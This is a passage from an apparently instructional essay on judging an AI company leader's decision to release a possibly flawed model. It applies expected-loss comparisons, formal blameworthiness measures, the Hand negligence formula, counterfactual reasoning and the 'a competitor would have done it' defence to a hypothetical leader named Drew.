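Drew releases the model. By the expected-effect standard, this is the worse choice whether or not a disaster follows.

That verdict can be hard to accept, because releasing would usually have turned out better. In 95 cases out of 100, the model would have done no harm, and a delay would have wasted 3 each time. In one more case, the delay would also have been wasted, because the company would still have missed a disastrous flaw. Delay would have been better in only the other four cases, but it would have saved 97 in each. Someone who judged Drew by results alone would nearly always approve of the release.

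The table also covers only two options. If Drew could have released the model to a few trusted customers with an expected loss of 2, delaying would have been a mistake too. Companies do have this option. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) notes that Anthropic gave one powerful model only to selected parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more broadly.

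### Two formulas for blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a way to turn such a comparison into a degree of blameworthiness. They start with how much the choice raised the chance of the bad outcome:

δ = max(0, P(disaster | do(release)) − P(disaster | do(delay)))

The "max" makes δ zero if releasing was the safer option. They then allow for the cost of the alternative. In their example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and Tom died because Bob did nothing. Here δ is 1, the highest possible value, but we don't usually blame people like Bob. The full formula is therefore

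degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(c(delay) − c(release), 0)) / N

where c is the cost of taking an option. The judge chooses N, which has to be larger than the cost of any option. The larger N is, the less the cost of the alternative counts as an excuse. If there are several alternatives, the judge works out the figure for each and uses the highest.

For Drew, δ is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, and delaying costs 3 more than releasing, so the degree of blameworthiness is

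0.04 × (N − 3) / N

This comes to 0.02 if N is 6 and 0.036 if N is 30, and it always stays below 0.04. On a scale from 0 to 1, that seems very low for gambling with a disaster. The figure is low because the formula includes how much Drew raised the chance of the disaster, but not how bad the disaster would be. Raising the chance of a broken window by 4 percentage points would give the same result if the costs of the options were the same. A judge who thinks people should take more care when more is at stake has to account for that separately.

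The formula doesn't depend on what happened afterwards, so Drew's figure is the same after a disaster as after a quiet year. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call blameworthiness in their sense "purely prospective". They treat causation, which does depend on what happened, as a separate part of moral responsibility. This agrees with scepticism about moral luck but gives sceptics no new argument, because the definition leaves the outcome out.

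The figure can also be positive when the choice was right. Suppose the delay would have caused a loss of 5 instead of 3. Its total expected loss would then be 6, so releasing, at 5, would be the better choice. But δ would still be 0.04, and Drew would still be blameworthy to some degree for a disaster. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner similarly accept that someone who diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five is, in their sense, fully blameworthy for the one death. The figure covers only that death and leaves out the five lives saved. A judge should therefore compare the total expected losses first, and use the formula only if the leader made the worse choice.

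The formula also reduces the blame on people who expect others to behave badly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine fishermen who will destroy their fishery if more than a few of them overfish. If each has good reason to think that the rest will overfish anyway, holding back would barely change the chance of a collapse, so each has low blameworthiness even though together they destroy the fishery. AI companies are in a similar position if each expects its competitors to release dangerous models whatever it does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the fishery result disconcerting and suggest also assessing the group as if it were one person, whose blameworthiness would be close to 1. They leave open how to divide that blame among the members.

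An earlier definition, from *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004), deals more directly with shared outcomes. It sets a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome at 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that person did. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6.

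The *degree of blame* is then the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected to have, given what they believed before acting:

degree of blame = sum of (probability of each situation × degree of responsibility in that situation)

Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One has live bullets and the other nine have blanks, but none of them knows who has which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each had a one-in-ten chance of firing the fatal shot, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

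An inquiry might use this definition if a developer, a hospital and a software supplier had all contributed to an accident. It is less suitable for Drew, because the main question there is whether there was a better alternative, and Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions. In their example, President Truman was partly to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but to decide whether he acted reprehensibly we would also have to consider what else he could have done.

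Someone has to build a causal model before either definition gives a number. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this an advantage, because people then argue about which model best describes the world. In Drew's case, they would argue about whether the chance of a flaw was 10% and whether a delay would have caught 80% of flaws.

### The barge and the Hand formula

Courts often make a similar comparison when they decide whether someone was negligent. The Hand formula, which the students in the drawbridge experiment had to apply, comes from a dispute about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a New York pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. It sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the man in charge of the barge had gone ashore the previous afternoon, and nobody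 else was aboard to notice the leak.

Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, had to decide whether a barge's owner was at fault for the absence of the barge's attendant. Under his formula, the owner was at fault if the burden of adequate precautions (B) was less than the chance that the barge would break away (P) times the harm that would follow (L).

Hand didn't put numbers into his formula. He pointed out that wartime traffic had filled the harbour and that tugs were constantly moving barges in and out, so it was reasonable to expect some careless work. Against that, he wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless there was a good excuse for the absence.

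In Drew's case, B is 3 and L is 100. Delay would have reduced the chance of disaster from 5% to 1%, so P is 4 percentage points and P × L is 4. Since 3 is less than 4, releasing without the delay was negligent.

It would be a mistake to use the full 5% for P, because a delay would not have removed the whole risk. Suppose the delay would have cost 4.5. With P at 5%, Drew would seem negligent, since 4.5 is less than 5. But the total expected loss from delaying would have been 5.5, so releasing was the better choice. (In the third step's example, it was correct to use the whole probability of an attack, because waiting two weeks was certain to close the hole.)

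The same point applies to precautions that don't achieve much. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest applies the Hand formula to human oversight of AI and argues that having a human present is not enough by itself. Rules that require oversight are based on the assumption that the person has the attention and technical insight to monitor systems with superhuman capabilities. If the person can't follow what the system is doing, oversight barely reduces P, however much the company spends on it.

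The formula matters for AI companies because, according to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. A company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, according to an article on the legal site Lawfare. L therefore includes harm to people who never used the model, such as the patients in Ames's case.

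Ramakrishnan favours negligence over stricter forms of liability, partly because it lets courts consider benefits to people outside the company. But he warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. If a company never looks for a flaw, its files will contain no evidence of a high P. Whether that should help its chief executive depends on whose probabilities the judge uses.

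### Whose probabilities count

The 10% chance of a flaw could be Drew's own estimate or the one the evidence supported. A judge could instead use the true chance, which would differ if, for example, the model never had the flaw.

The philosopher Frank Jackson devised a case that shows what is wrong with using the truth. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, and Jill has no way of telling which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* puts numbers on the case. If a complete cure is worth 100, relief is worth 90 and death is worth −100, then drug A has an expected value of 90. Drugs B and C each have an expected value of

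0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0

A doctor who knew everything would prescribe the cure, which is either B or C. Jill should prescribe A, even though she is certain it isn't the best drug. We would blame her for prescribing B even if it turned out to be the cure. Drew's delay is similar. It will probably look like a waste afterwards, but it protects against a much worse result.

According to Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, the philosopher Fred Feldman disagreed, insisting that in a case like Jill's the right choice was still whichever drug was actually best. Mason rejects his view, but grants that the example alone doesn't prove him wrong. She points out that people talk about the right choice for different purposes. If Jill later discovers that a patient's blood type determines which drug is the cure, she may say that B would have been right, because she wants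 to do better next time. John may say that she was right to choose the safe drug, because he wants doctors who act rationally. Both can be correct under the first step's distinction between wrong ex post and wrong ex ante. If Drew's model had no flaw, releasing it was right ex post but wrong ex ante, and blame depends on the ex ante judgment.

Using the leader's own estimate would be too generous to people who are careless or overconfident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man who drinks several bottles of beer, drives and runs over a pedestrian. He may have sincerely believed that an accident was unlikely, but we clearly shouldn't use his estimate to decide how blameworthy he is. In their other example, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition. He thought the drug was safe because he was too lazy to read the literature, which included a specific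 warning. They would judge him by the probabilities he would have assigned after reading it.

Chockler and Halpern make the same distinction, and note that legal theories have also used what a person believes after the event. After a patient dies, a doctor will probably think it more likely than before that the drug she prescribed was dangerous. She can reasonably use this new estimate to decide whether to prescribe the drug again. But a judge who used it to blame her for the first prescription would introduce the hindsight that the third step is meant to exclude.

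It is best to judge Drew by the estimate that a reasonable person would have reached on the evidence, including any evidence that Drew had a duty to look for. Mason defends a similar standard. Her reasonable person is good enough at estimating probabilities but not perfectly rational, since few real people could be. If the tests supported a 10% chance of a flaw and Drew sincerely believed it was 1%, releasing was still the worse choice. The sixth step considers how much to blame a leader for a mistaken estimate.

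### When the estimates disagree

Reasonable people can reach very different estimates from the same evidence about AI. There may be no similar releases to count, and informed opinion can change sharply within a year, as the AI Futures Project's revised forecasts showed.

Some of this disagreement doesn't affect the decision. The chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century is different from P(disaster | do(release)) for Drew's model. One expert may think that humanity is probably doomed and another that the danger is imaginary, yet both may agree that a delay would reduce the risk from this model by about 4 percentage points. Reviewers should ask experts how much the choice would have changed the risk, because a general forecast about AI is of little use in judging the decision.

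When experts disagree about the choice itself, it helps to work out the probability of a flaw at which the verdict would change. If q is that probability, the expected loss is 50q for releasing and 10q + 3 for delaying. These are equal when q is 7.5%. If every serious estimate was above that, Drew made the worse choice, and there is no need to decide between 10% and 40%.

The hard case is when the estimates fall on both sides of the line. Suppose one competent team had put the chance of a flaw at 2% and another at 30%. The expected loss is then between 1 and 15 for releasing, and between 3.2 and 6 for delaying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to choose when the evidence supports only a range of probabilities:

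- On one view, it is simply indeterminate which option Drew ought to have chosen.
- A more permissive view allows any option that is best on at least one of the probabilities in the range. Drew could then have done either. A leader who wanted to release could nearly always find one optimist, and if experts disagree widely enough, this view permits almost anything.
- Other views are more cautious when the odds are unclear. A simple version compares the highest expected loss of each option, which is 15 for releasing and 6 for delaying, so Drew should have delayed. On this version, one extreme pessimist could block almost any release.

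A judge could instead average the two estimates to get 16%, which favours delay. But this treats the two teams as equally credible, and people may disagree about whether they are.

All these methods depend heavily on which estimates the judge includes. It seems fair to include only those that someone had given reasons for by the day of the decision, and to be wary of any from people who stood to gain from the release. If the remaining estimates still fall on both sides of 7.5%, the judge should say that the expected-effect standard doesn't settle whether Drew was wrong. In that case, how Drew handled the disagreement is a better basis for criticism.

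### When nobody can price the loss

Setting the harm from a disaster at 100 and the harm from a delay at 3 may seem to assume that deaths and lost revenue can be measured on the same scale. Some losses could also be too large for any payment to make good. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, argues that a single failure of a powerful AI model could do more damage than any victim, insurer or company using the model could absorb. The group therefore wants developers to be strictly liable for catastrophes, which would mean courts didn't have to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

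But a judge can compare Drew's options without knowing exactly how bad a disaster would be. Delay reduces the chance of disaster by 4 percentage points, or one in 25, so it is the better choice if a disaster would be more than 25 times as bad as the delay. Someone who has no idea how many short delays would be as bad as a thousand deaths may still be sure that the deaths are much worse than 25 delays. If so, the verdict against Drew doesn't depend on the figure of 100.

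This reply works less well when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose the disaster is human extinction, and the judge counts it as a loss of a million. A delay that counts as a loss of 3 is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than three in a million, a difference too small for any test to measure. The same reasoning could then justify another delay. Some people will think such caution is appropriate when everyone's life is at stake. Others will take it as a sign that the method is flawed, because the judgment would depend on tiny probabilities that nobody can check.

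Companies and regulators could avoid pricing disasters by setting a limit on risk, such as never releasing a model with more than a 2% chance of causing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two problems with limits of this kind. It is hard to justify choosing 2% over 1% or 3%, and small risks add up. If a company makes 50 releases, each with an independent 2% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

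1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Every release stays within the limit, but hardly anyone would approve of the whole series. A limit on the company's total risk for the year would avoid this. But every release would then use up part of the allowance, and the company would still have to compare benefits and risks to decide which releases were worth it.

### Who bears the risk

Adding up expected losses can also hide who would suffer them. Suppose again that the delay would have cost 5, so that releasing has the lower expected loss, 5 rather than 6. If the company would have paid for the whole delay, Drew saved it 5 by exposing strangers to an extra 4% chance of disaster. This is harder to defend than the gamble of Williams's trustee, because most of the gains go to the company.

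A ban on imposing any risk on others would be far too strict. It would rule out driving a friend to the airport, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, carries some chance of killing a pedestrian. The Encyclopedia quotes a more plausible principle from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if society distributes such risks fairly and the whole arrangement benefits that person. Most pedestrians benefit from a system that allows driving. Anyone judging Drew's release would have to ask whether the people at risk benefit from a system in which companies release models like this one, and whether that system distributes the risks fairly.

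Mason suggests in a note that, when risks fall mainly on one person or group, it may sometimes be better to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. That rule doesn't help in Drew's case. Taken literally, it favours releasing at once, because a disaster can still happen after a delay, and the total loss would then be 103 instead of 100. Another proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Lara Buchak, is to evaluate risks to people according to their own attitudes to risk. If hospital patients are more afraid of a rare catastrophe than Drew is, their caution should count. But Drew would have to find out their attitudes, and patients may disagree.

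At the least, a judge can list the losses for each group separately. If the loss from the delay is 5, releasing has an expected loss of 5 for outsiders and nothing for the company, while delaying has an expected loss of 1 for outsiders and 5 for the company. If the judge counts losses to outsiders double because they never agreed to the risk, releasing comes to 10 and delaying to 7, so delaying becomes the better option. No formula shows that double is the right weight, so the judge has to state the weight and defend it. The judge should also check that the company would have borne the whole loss from the delay. If the model would have helped doctors diagnose patients sooner, some of that loss would have fallen on patients too.

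## Fifth step: ask what would have happened otherwise

Suppose Drew released the model and it caused a disaster. Most people will want to know whether a delay would have prevented it, which is a question for the counterfactual standard.

### Working out a counterfactual

In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl (2013) describes a three-step method. First, you use what happened to update your beliefs about the hidden facts of the case. Second, you change the choice but leave alone everything that doesn't depend on it. Third, you work out the new result. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls these steps *abduction*, *action* and *prediction*.

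In Drew's example, a flawed model had a 50% chance of causing a disaster. We can think of this as the chance of a trigger, such as a criminal group discovering and using the flaw. A disaster requires both the flaw and the trigger, so once it has happened, we know that both were present.

Now suppose that Drew had delayed. The company would have had an 80% chance of finding and removing the flaw, which would have prevented the disaster. In the other 20% of cases it would have missed the flaw and released the model anyway, and the result would have depended on the trigger. If the judge holds the trigger fixed, the criminals attack the later release too, and the disaster still happens. The delay would then have averted the disaster with a probability of 80%. If the judge draws the trigger afresh, like rolling a die again, a flawed model has a 50% chance of escaping attack, and the probability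 is

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%

The 80% chance of finding the flaw also needs checking. It was an estimate for a flaw of unknown kind, and after a disaster investigators often know exactly what the flaw was. The chance of finding it may have been close to 100% if Drew's staff had planned to test the attack that exploited it, or close to zero if nobody in the field had thought of such an attack. The judge should consider only tests that the staff had planned or would probably have run, because anyone who already knows the flaw can imagine a test that finds it.

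### Would the trigger have been the same?

A delay would probably have helped whether the figure is 80% or 90%, but the judge's treatment of the trigger can change the answer if the company was less likely to find the flaw. Suppose its chance was only 40%. A delay would then have averted the disaster with a probability of 40% if the judge holds the trigger fixed, and 70% if the judge draws it afresh. A court that asked whether a delay would more likely than not have prevented the disaster would answer no with the first method and yes with the second.

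Collecting more records wouldn't settle the matter, because in the original example disasters would follow 5% of immediate releases and 1% of delayed ones on either assumption. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) gives an example in which two models fit all the same frequencies, but one implies that the outcome would certainly have been different and the other that it certainly would not have been. Beretta (2026) explains in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* that a counterfactual depends on exactly how a cause produces its effect, and that nobody can directly test many of the assumptions needed.

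A purer version of the problem comes from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Someone tosses a random coin, and while it is in the air you decline to bet on heads. It lands heads. It seems obvious that if you had bet, you would have won. Phillips (2007), in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, describes a man who narrowly misses a plane, which then crashes because of unexpected chance events. His absence did nothing to cause those events, so it is natural to think that he would have died if he had caught the plane. Loewenstein, in *Morgenbesser's Coin*, says the consensus is that we should hold the coin's result fixed, but that there is good reason to question this consensus.

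Goodsell (2021) argues in *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin* that the consensus is wrong. Imagine infinitely many isolated coins that all land heads, and pick one. It seems that your coin would still have landed heads if the others had landed in a normal pattern, with infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails. But one coin makes no difference to whether an infinite set has such a pattern, so supposing that the others had landed in a normal pattern is equivalent to supposing that the whole set had. Your coin would therefore still have landed heads if the whole set had landed in a normal pattern. The same reasoning applies to every coin, so all of them would have landed heads, which contradicts the supposition that infinitely many landed tails. Goodsell assumes that equivalent suppositions have the same consequences, which many philosophers accept but some reject.

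The opposite view has awkward results too. Goodsell discusses an objection from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, in which your rival wins a random lottery at odds of one in a million. If we had to draw every chance event again, it seems your rival would almost certainly have lost if you had scratched your nose a moment earlier.

Beckers offers a rule that an inquiry could use, although he defends it only for causal models that include all the relevant causes. The judge keeps an event as it was if the new choice would have left its causes unchanged, and otherwise draws it again. If the criminals had decided months earlier to attack Drew's model whenever it came out, a delay would not have changed their plan, so the judge should keep the attack. If a user happened to find the flaw by typing an odd question on the first day, a delay would have changed who was using the model and what they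 typed, so the judge should draw again. If the judge can't tell from the file which case is closer to the truth, they can report both figures.

### One case can vindicate the worse choice

In the fourth step, releasing was the worse choice by 1. The counterfactual standard gives the same result on average, but not in every case.

Suppose the judge holds the trigger fixed. In the 95% of cases that end well, a delay would have cost 3 and achieved nothing, so releasing looks better by 3. In the 5% that end in disaster, releasing cost 100. A delay would have cost 3 and left a 20% chance of the same disaster, for an expected loss of 23, so releasing looks worse by 77. The average is

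0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 77 = −1

The average is the same if the judge draws the trigger afresh:

| | Ends well (95%) | Ends in disaster (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger held fixed | Releasing better by 3 | Releasing worse by 77 | Releasing worse by 1 |
| Trigger drawn afresh | Releasing better by about 3.5 | Releasing worse by 87 | Releasing worse by 1 |

(The 3 becomes 3.5 because some models that did no harm had the flaw, and a fresh draw might have brought an attack on them after a delay.)

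Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, prove a general version of this result. They compare an action with a default action. The action's *harm* is how much better the default would have turned out, in cases where it would have turned out better, and its *benefit* is the reverse. They show that

expected benefit − expected harm = expected value of the action − expected value of the default

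If delay is the default and the trigger stays fixed, then in 96 cases out of 100 releasing saves 3, and in the other four it loses 97. The expected benefit is 2.88 and the expected harm is 3.88, so the difference is again −1.

But an inquiry into Drew's decision can examine only one case, and 19 times out of 20 that case will make the release look right.

The standard is just as unfair to cautious leaders. If Drew had delayed, there was a 92% chance that the company would have found nothing, either because there was no flaw or because it missed one. In those cases the delay looks like a waste of 3. In the other 8%, the company finds a flaw that had an even chance of causing a disaster, so the delay looks better by 47. Delay is better by 1 on average, which makes it the better choice. But a board that judged each decision by its own counterfactual would criticise Drew for delaying 92% of the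 time.

### What the standard is good for

Counterfactuals are the right tool for finding out what difference a choice made. If the patients' families want to know whether Ames's release caused the deaths, telling them that the risk beforehand was one in fifty won't answer their question. Whether the release caused the deaths usually also affects how much compensation the company owes. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), a paper on causal inference, makes a similar distinction. It associates harm in a specific case with attributing responsibility, and describes the share of a population that a treatment would leave worse off as the natural measure of risk for evaluating a policy.

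A company can also learn from counterfactuals. If the tests that the safety staff asked for would have caught the attack, the company should run them next time. If they would have missed it, the company needs different tests, even if Ames was wrong to refuse the original ones. These lessons are about particular safeguards. A company that used a single case to decide whether to delay releases in general would usually conclude that delays are a waste.

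The counterfactual standard is misleading for blame and praise. If Boyd had granted the extra two weeks, users would have had to wait and nobody would have been safer, because the criminals never tried Boyd's model. So in Boyd's case, refusing the tests turned out better than granting them. Ames refused the same request for the same reasons, and if the tests would have found the hole, patients died because of the refusal. Using this standard to decide who was at fault would make fault depend on what the criminals chose to do. A believer in resultant moral luck could still use it to decide how much blame the deaths add to an existing fault.

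### Should harm count for more than benefit?

Statisticians disagree about whether counterfactuals should also guide future choices. Richens and colleagues think they should, and illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while the second cures 80% and kills 20%. Eighty percent of patients survive with either treatment, but about one in ten of those given the second die when they would have recovered untreated. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the first treatment, and propose an extra penalty for expected harm, so that an action that harms some people has to bring a benefit larger than the harm.

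Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this general approach "dangerously misguided". In one of their examples, 49% of patients recover if treated and 21% recover if not. With only that information, no rule would produce more recoveries than treating everyone. The figures are consistent with the treatment harming anywhere from none to 21% of patients. A trial can't show the true share, because no one can both treat and not treat the same patient. If doctors withheld the treatment for fear of this hidden harm, fewer patients would recover. On the *interventionist* view described in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), a patient should instead choose the treatment with the highest expected utility, given what is known about people like them.

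*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) gives more support to counting harm. It describes ten similar people who would benefit on average from a treatment that would harm five of them, and it recommends considering the rate of harm as well as the average effect. The example gives a good reason to look for whatever distinguishes the five who would benefit from the five who would be harmed. But if nobody can tell them apart, withholding the treatment from all ten is still worse on average than treating them all.

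The most striking objection comes from Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*. You have to play with a gun that has a one-in-six chance of killing you, unless you switch to one with a one-in-seven chance. Obviously you should switch. But suppose you count being killed by the switch as twice as bad as being saved by it is good. If the two guns are independent, switching saves you with a probability of 6/42 and kills you with a probability of 5/42. The value of switching is then

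0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21

so the rule tells you to keep the more dangerous gun.

Gelman and Mikhaeil think the extra weight on harm makes no sense when each gun's result comes from a fresh spin, because switching raises your chance of survival. But they don't reject it altogether. They compare the guns with two snakebite antidotes, one of which fails for the sixth of the population with a certain genetic condition, and the other for the seventh with a different condition. The numbers are the same, but switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved. As with Drew's trigger, it matters whether the uncertainty is about a fixed fact or a new draw. Quoting the poker saying "Evaluate the strategy, not the play," they also allow that a firm habit of doing no harm may be worth keeping even if it sometimes leads to worse decisions.

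Another objection is that comparing options by the harm they cause can produce circular rankings. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis: no treatment, strong antibiotics and weak antibiotics. Strong antibiotics are at least as likely to help as to harm compared with no treatment, and so are weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A doctor who switched from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones, to avoid harm would end up with a treatment more harmful than none.

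Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend giving harm extra weight. They accept that circles can arise when the basis of comparison changes with the options on offer. But they prove that preferences can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and so avoid circles, if those preferences cover what would have happened under every option as well as what did happen. They also argue that the rule that looks absurd in Russian roulette can be sensible elsewhere. Suppose a judge must choose between releasing people before trial and imposing cash bail, with the same numbers as for the guns. Bail prevents the rearrest of about 14% of those arrested, but causes the rearrest of about 12% who would otherwise have avoided it. A judge might reasonably refuse to impose bail, because it is worse for the state to cause harm than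 to fail to prevent it.

So giving harm extra weight can be coherent, but that doesn't make it useful to someone judging Drew. Koch and colleagues report that only one class of these measures has an expected value that data can always determine. With only two options, any measure in that class ranks them the same way as some ordinary measure that ignores counterfactuals. Mueller and Pearl had argued that counterfactual analysis is vital because it can detect harm that ordinary analysis misses. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) replies that, under their minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree on whether there is harm when both use the same information.

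The verdict also depends on which option is the default. If delay is the default, releasing has an expected benefit of 2.88 and an expected harm of 3.88, and counting harm double makes releasing look even worse. If releasing is the default, delaying has an expected benefit of 3.88 and an expected harm of 2.88. Doubling that harm gives 5.76, which is more than the benefit, so Drew should release. Companies will naturally say that releasing is the default, and regulators may say the opposite.

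But both sides in this dispute would have people choose by averages worked out before anyone knows the outcome, not by the result of a single case. So even someone who gives harm extra weight has no reason to approve of Drew's release just because the year was quiet.

### "Someone else would have done it"

Drew could reply that a competitor was about to release a model with the same flaw, so a delay would have changed nothing. People make a similar argument to defend Anthropic, which builds powerful AI even though it warns that such AI could be catastrophic. They say that if Anthropic stopped, its competitors would carry on, and the industry would lose a company that does valuable safety research and can influence regulation and other companies' standards.

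This defence is easy to confuse with a weaker claim. Pearl discusses two sentences about President Kennedy's assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is clearly true, because we know somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is much harder to believe, because it requires another assassin ready to act. Drew's defence is of the second kind, so it requires evidence of a competitor with the money, staff and intention to release a similar model.

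The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, doubts that there was such a competitor when large language models began to grow. The post argues that people who worried about AI helped to develop two things the industry needed. One was a way to train models on human feedback, which turned them into useful assistants. The other was a set of *scaling laws*. These predict how much a model will improve with more computing power, which made huge training runs a safer investment. The post cites the journalist Karen Hao's account of how Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, pushed for rapid scaling at OpenAI while many colleagues were sceptical. According to henryaj, it isn't obvious that anyone else was spending millions of dollars on such training. But henryaj also admits that "the counterfactual is unknown" and that all this might have happened anyway.

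The strength of this defence can depend on the date of the decision. By 2026, as henryaj notes, a Chinese company had released an open model nearly as good as one of Anthropic's, at a fraction of the price. If Anthropic had stopped then, its customers would have had close substitutes. That doesn't help justify the decision to scale up years earlier, especially if that decision helped start the race that produced those substitutes, because it would then have made a difference.

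The post compares this with the case of Leo Szilard, a physicist who realised that a nuclear chain reaction could be used to make a bomb. He kept his findings quiet, urged colleagues to do the same, and called for an American bomb only when he believed Germany was building one. Germany never came close, so the claim that a rival would have built the bomb first turned out to be false. Szilard could still have been right to act on it, given what he knew.

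Even if the competitors are real, the size of the effect is easy to overstate. Suppose an Anthropic employee thinks that the chance of catastrophe is 15% if Anthropic is the first to build superhuman AI, and 30% if a competitor is. It may seem that Anthropic's work halves the risk. But if Anthropic has only a one-in-four chance of being first, the overall risk is

0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 30% = 26.25%

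Without Anthropic, the risk of catastrophe would be 30%, so taking part lowers it by less than 4 percentage points. Taking part may also make competitors hurry. If that raises the risk from a competitor's AI above 35%, catastrophe is more likely with Anthropic in the race than without it. Critics and defenders can use the same calculation and disagree about which numbers to put into it.

### When each cause would have been enough

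In *overdetermination*, two or more causes each would have been enough to produce the outcome, as with Sara Bernstein's first pair of assassins. Their victim would have died even if one of them had stayed at home, so a simple counterfactual test implies that neither caused his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that decades of discussion have cast doubt on any simple counterfactual account of causation, and cases like this are one reason why. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* proposes a definition designed to handle cases that defeated earlier ones. Roughly, it allows us to ask whether the death would have depended on one assassin's shot if the other had not fired.

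The competitor in Drew's defence is more like a second assassin who waits in case the first one misses. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, and the simple test goes wrong here in the same way. Suppose the criminals who attacked the hospitals would have used Boyd's model if Ames's had not been available. Then the patients would have died even if Ames had waited. They would also have died if Boyd alone had waited, since the criminals used Ames's model. But if both had waited and fixed the hole, the patients might have lived.

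Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility gives a better answer than the simple test. Only one other thing, Boyd's release, has to change for the deaths to depend on what Ames did, so Ames's degree of responsibility is 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As with the fishermen in the fourth step, the withdrawal of all the leading AI companies could change a great deal even if one company's withdrawal might change very little.

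### What being replaceable excuses

If a competitor would have caused the same disaster at the same time, the charge that Drew's release made things worse is much weaker. This may matter for compensation, and it should count under the expected-effect standard if Drew had good evidence beforehand that the competitor would do so. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences may go further and say the release was right if it displaced something more dangerous.

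Many people will resist that conclusion. A hired killer doesn't become innocent because his employer had another killer ready to do the job. If the defence excused him, it would excuse the other killer too, and each would be less guilty because the other was also willing to commit the murder. Even people who judge by consequences can have a reason for a firm rule against some acts. Anyone with a lot to gain from an act will easily believe that others are about to do it, and a rule protects against that mistake.

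Releasing an AI model isn't murder, and much depends on how dangerous the model is and what good it does. But a leader who uses this defence should have to show that the replacement would have been as harmful and arrived as soon. If a competitor would have released a similar model six months later, Drew is still responsible for six months of danger, in which someone might have found the flaw. And the existence of competitors doesn't explain why Drew's model had to have a flaw that a short delay would probably have removed.

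The judge can also look at how Drew dealt with competitors at the time. A leader who sincerely believes stopping alone is useless has a strong reason to try to get everyone to stop. According to henryaj, the leaders of nearly all frontier AI companies now call for an agreement to slow down or pause. If Drew opposed such an agreement and then said competitors had left no alternative to continuing, that defence would be much harder to accept.

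## Sixth step: examine the quality of the reasoning

By the expected-effect standard, Drew should have delayed releasing the model, but this doesn't determine how much Drew is to blame. Drew might have dismissed a clear warning, or might have studied a confusing test report for a week and misread it. The reasoning standard distinguishes these cases because it is based on how well a leader gathered, weighed and acted on evidence.

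### Six questions about the decision

A judge can work through six questions, using the documents that the reviewers collected in the third step:

- Did the leader look for evidence that could have changed the decision? A test that everyone expected the model to pass counts for little.
- Did the leader consider real alternatives, such as releasing the model to a few trusted customers? An option that someone put in the board papers only to make the favourite look sensible doesn't count.
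- Did people who disagreed get a hearing and an answer? The leader may reject an objection, but should be able to say why.
- Did anyone state a probability? "The risk is low" could mean 1% or 10%, and in Drew's case those figures lead to opposite decisions.
- Did the leader deal with conflicts of interest? If Drew stood to earn a bonus for releasing by June, someone without a bonus should have checked the estimate.
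- Did the leader act on what they believed?

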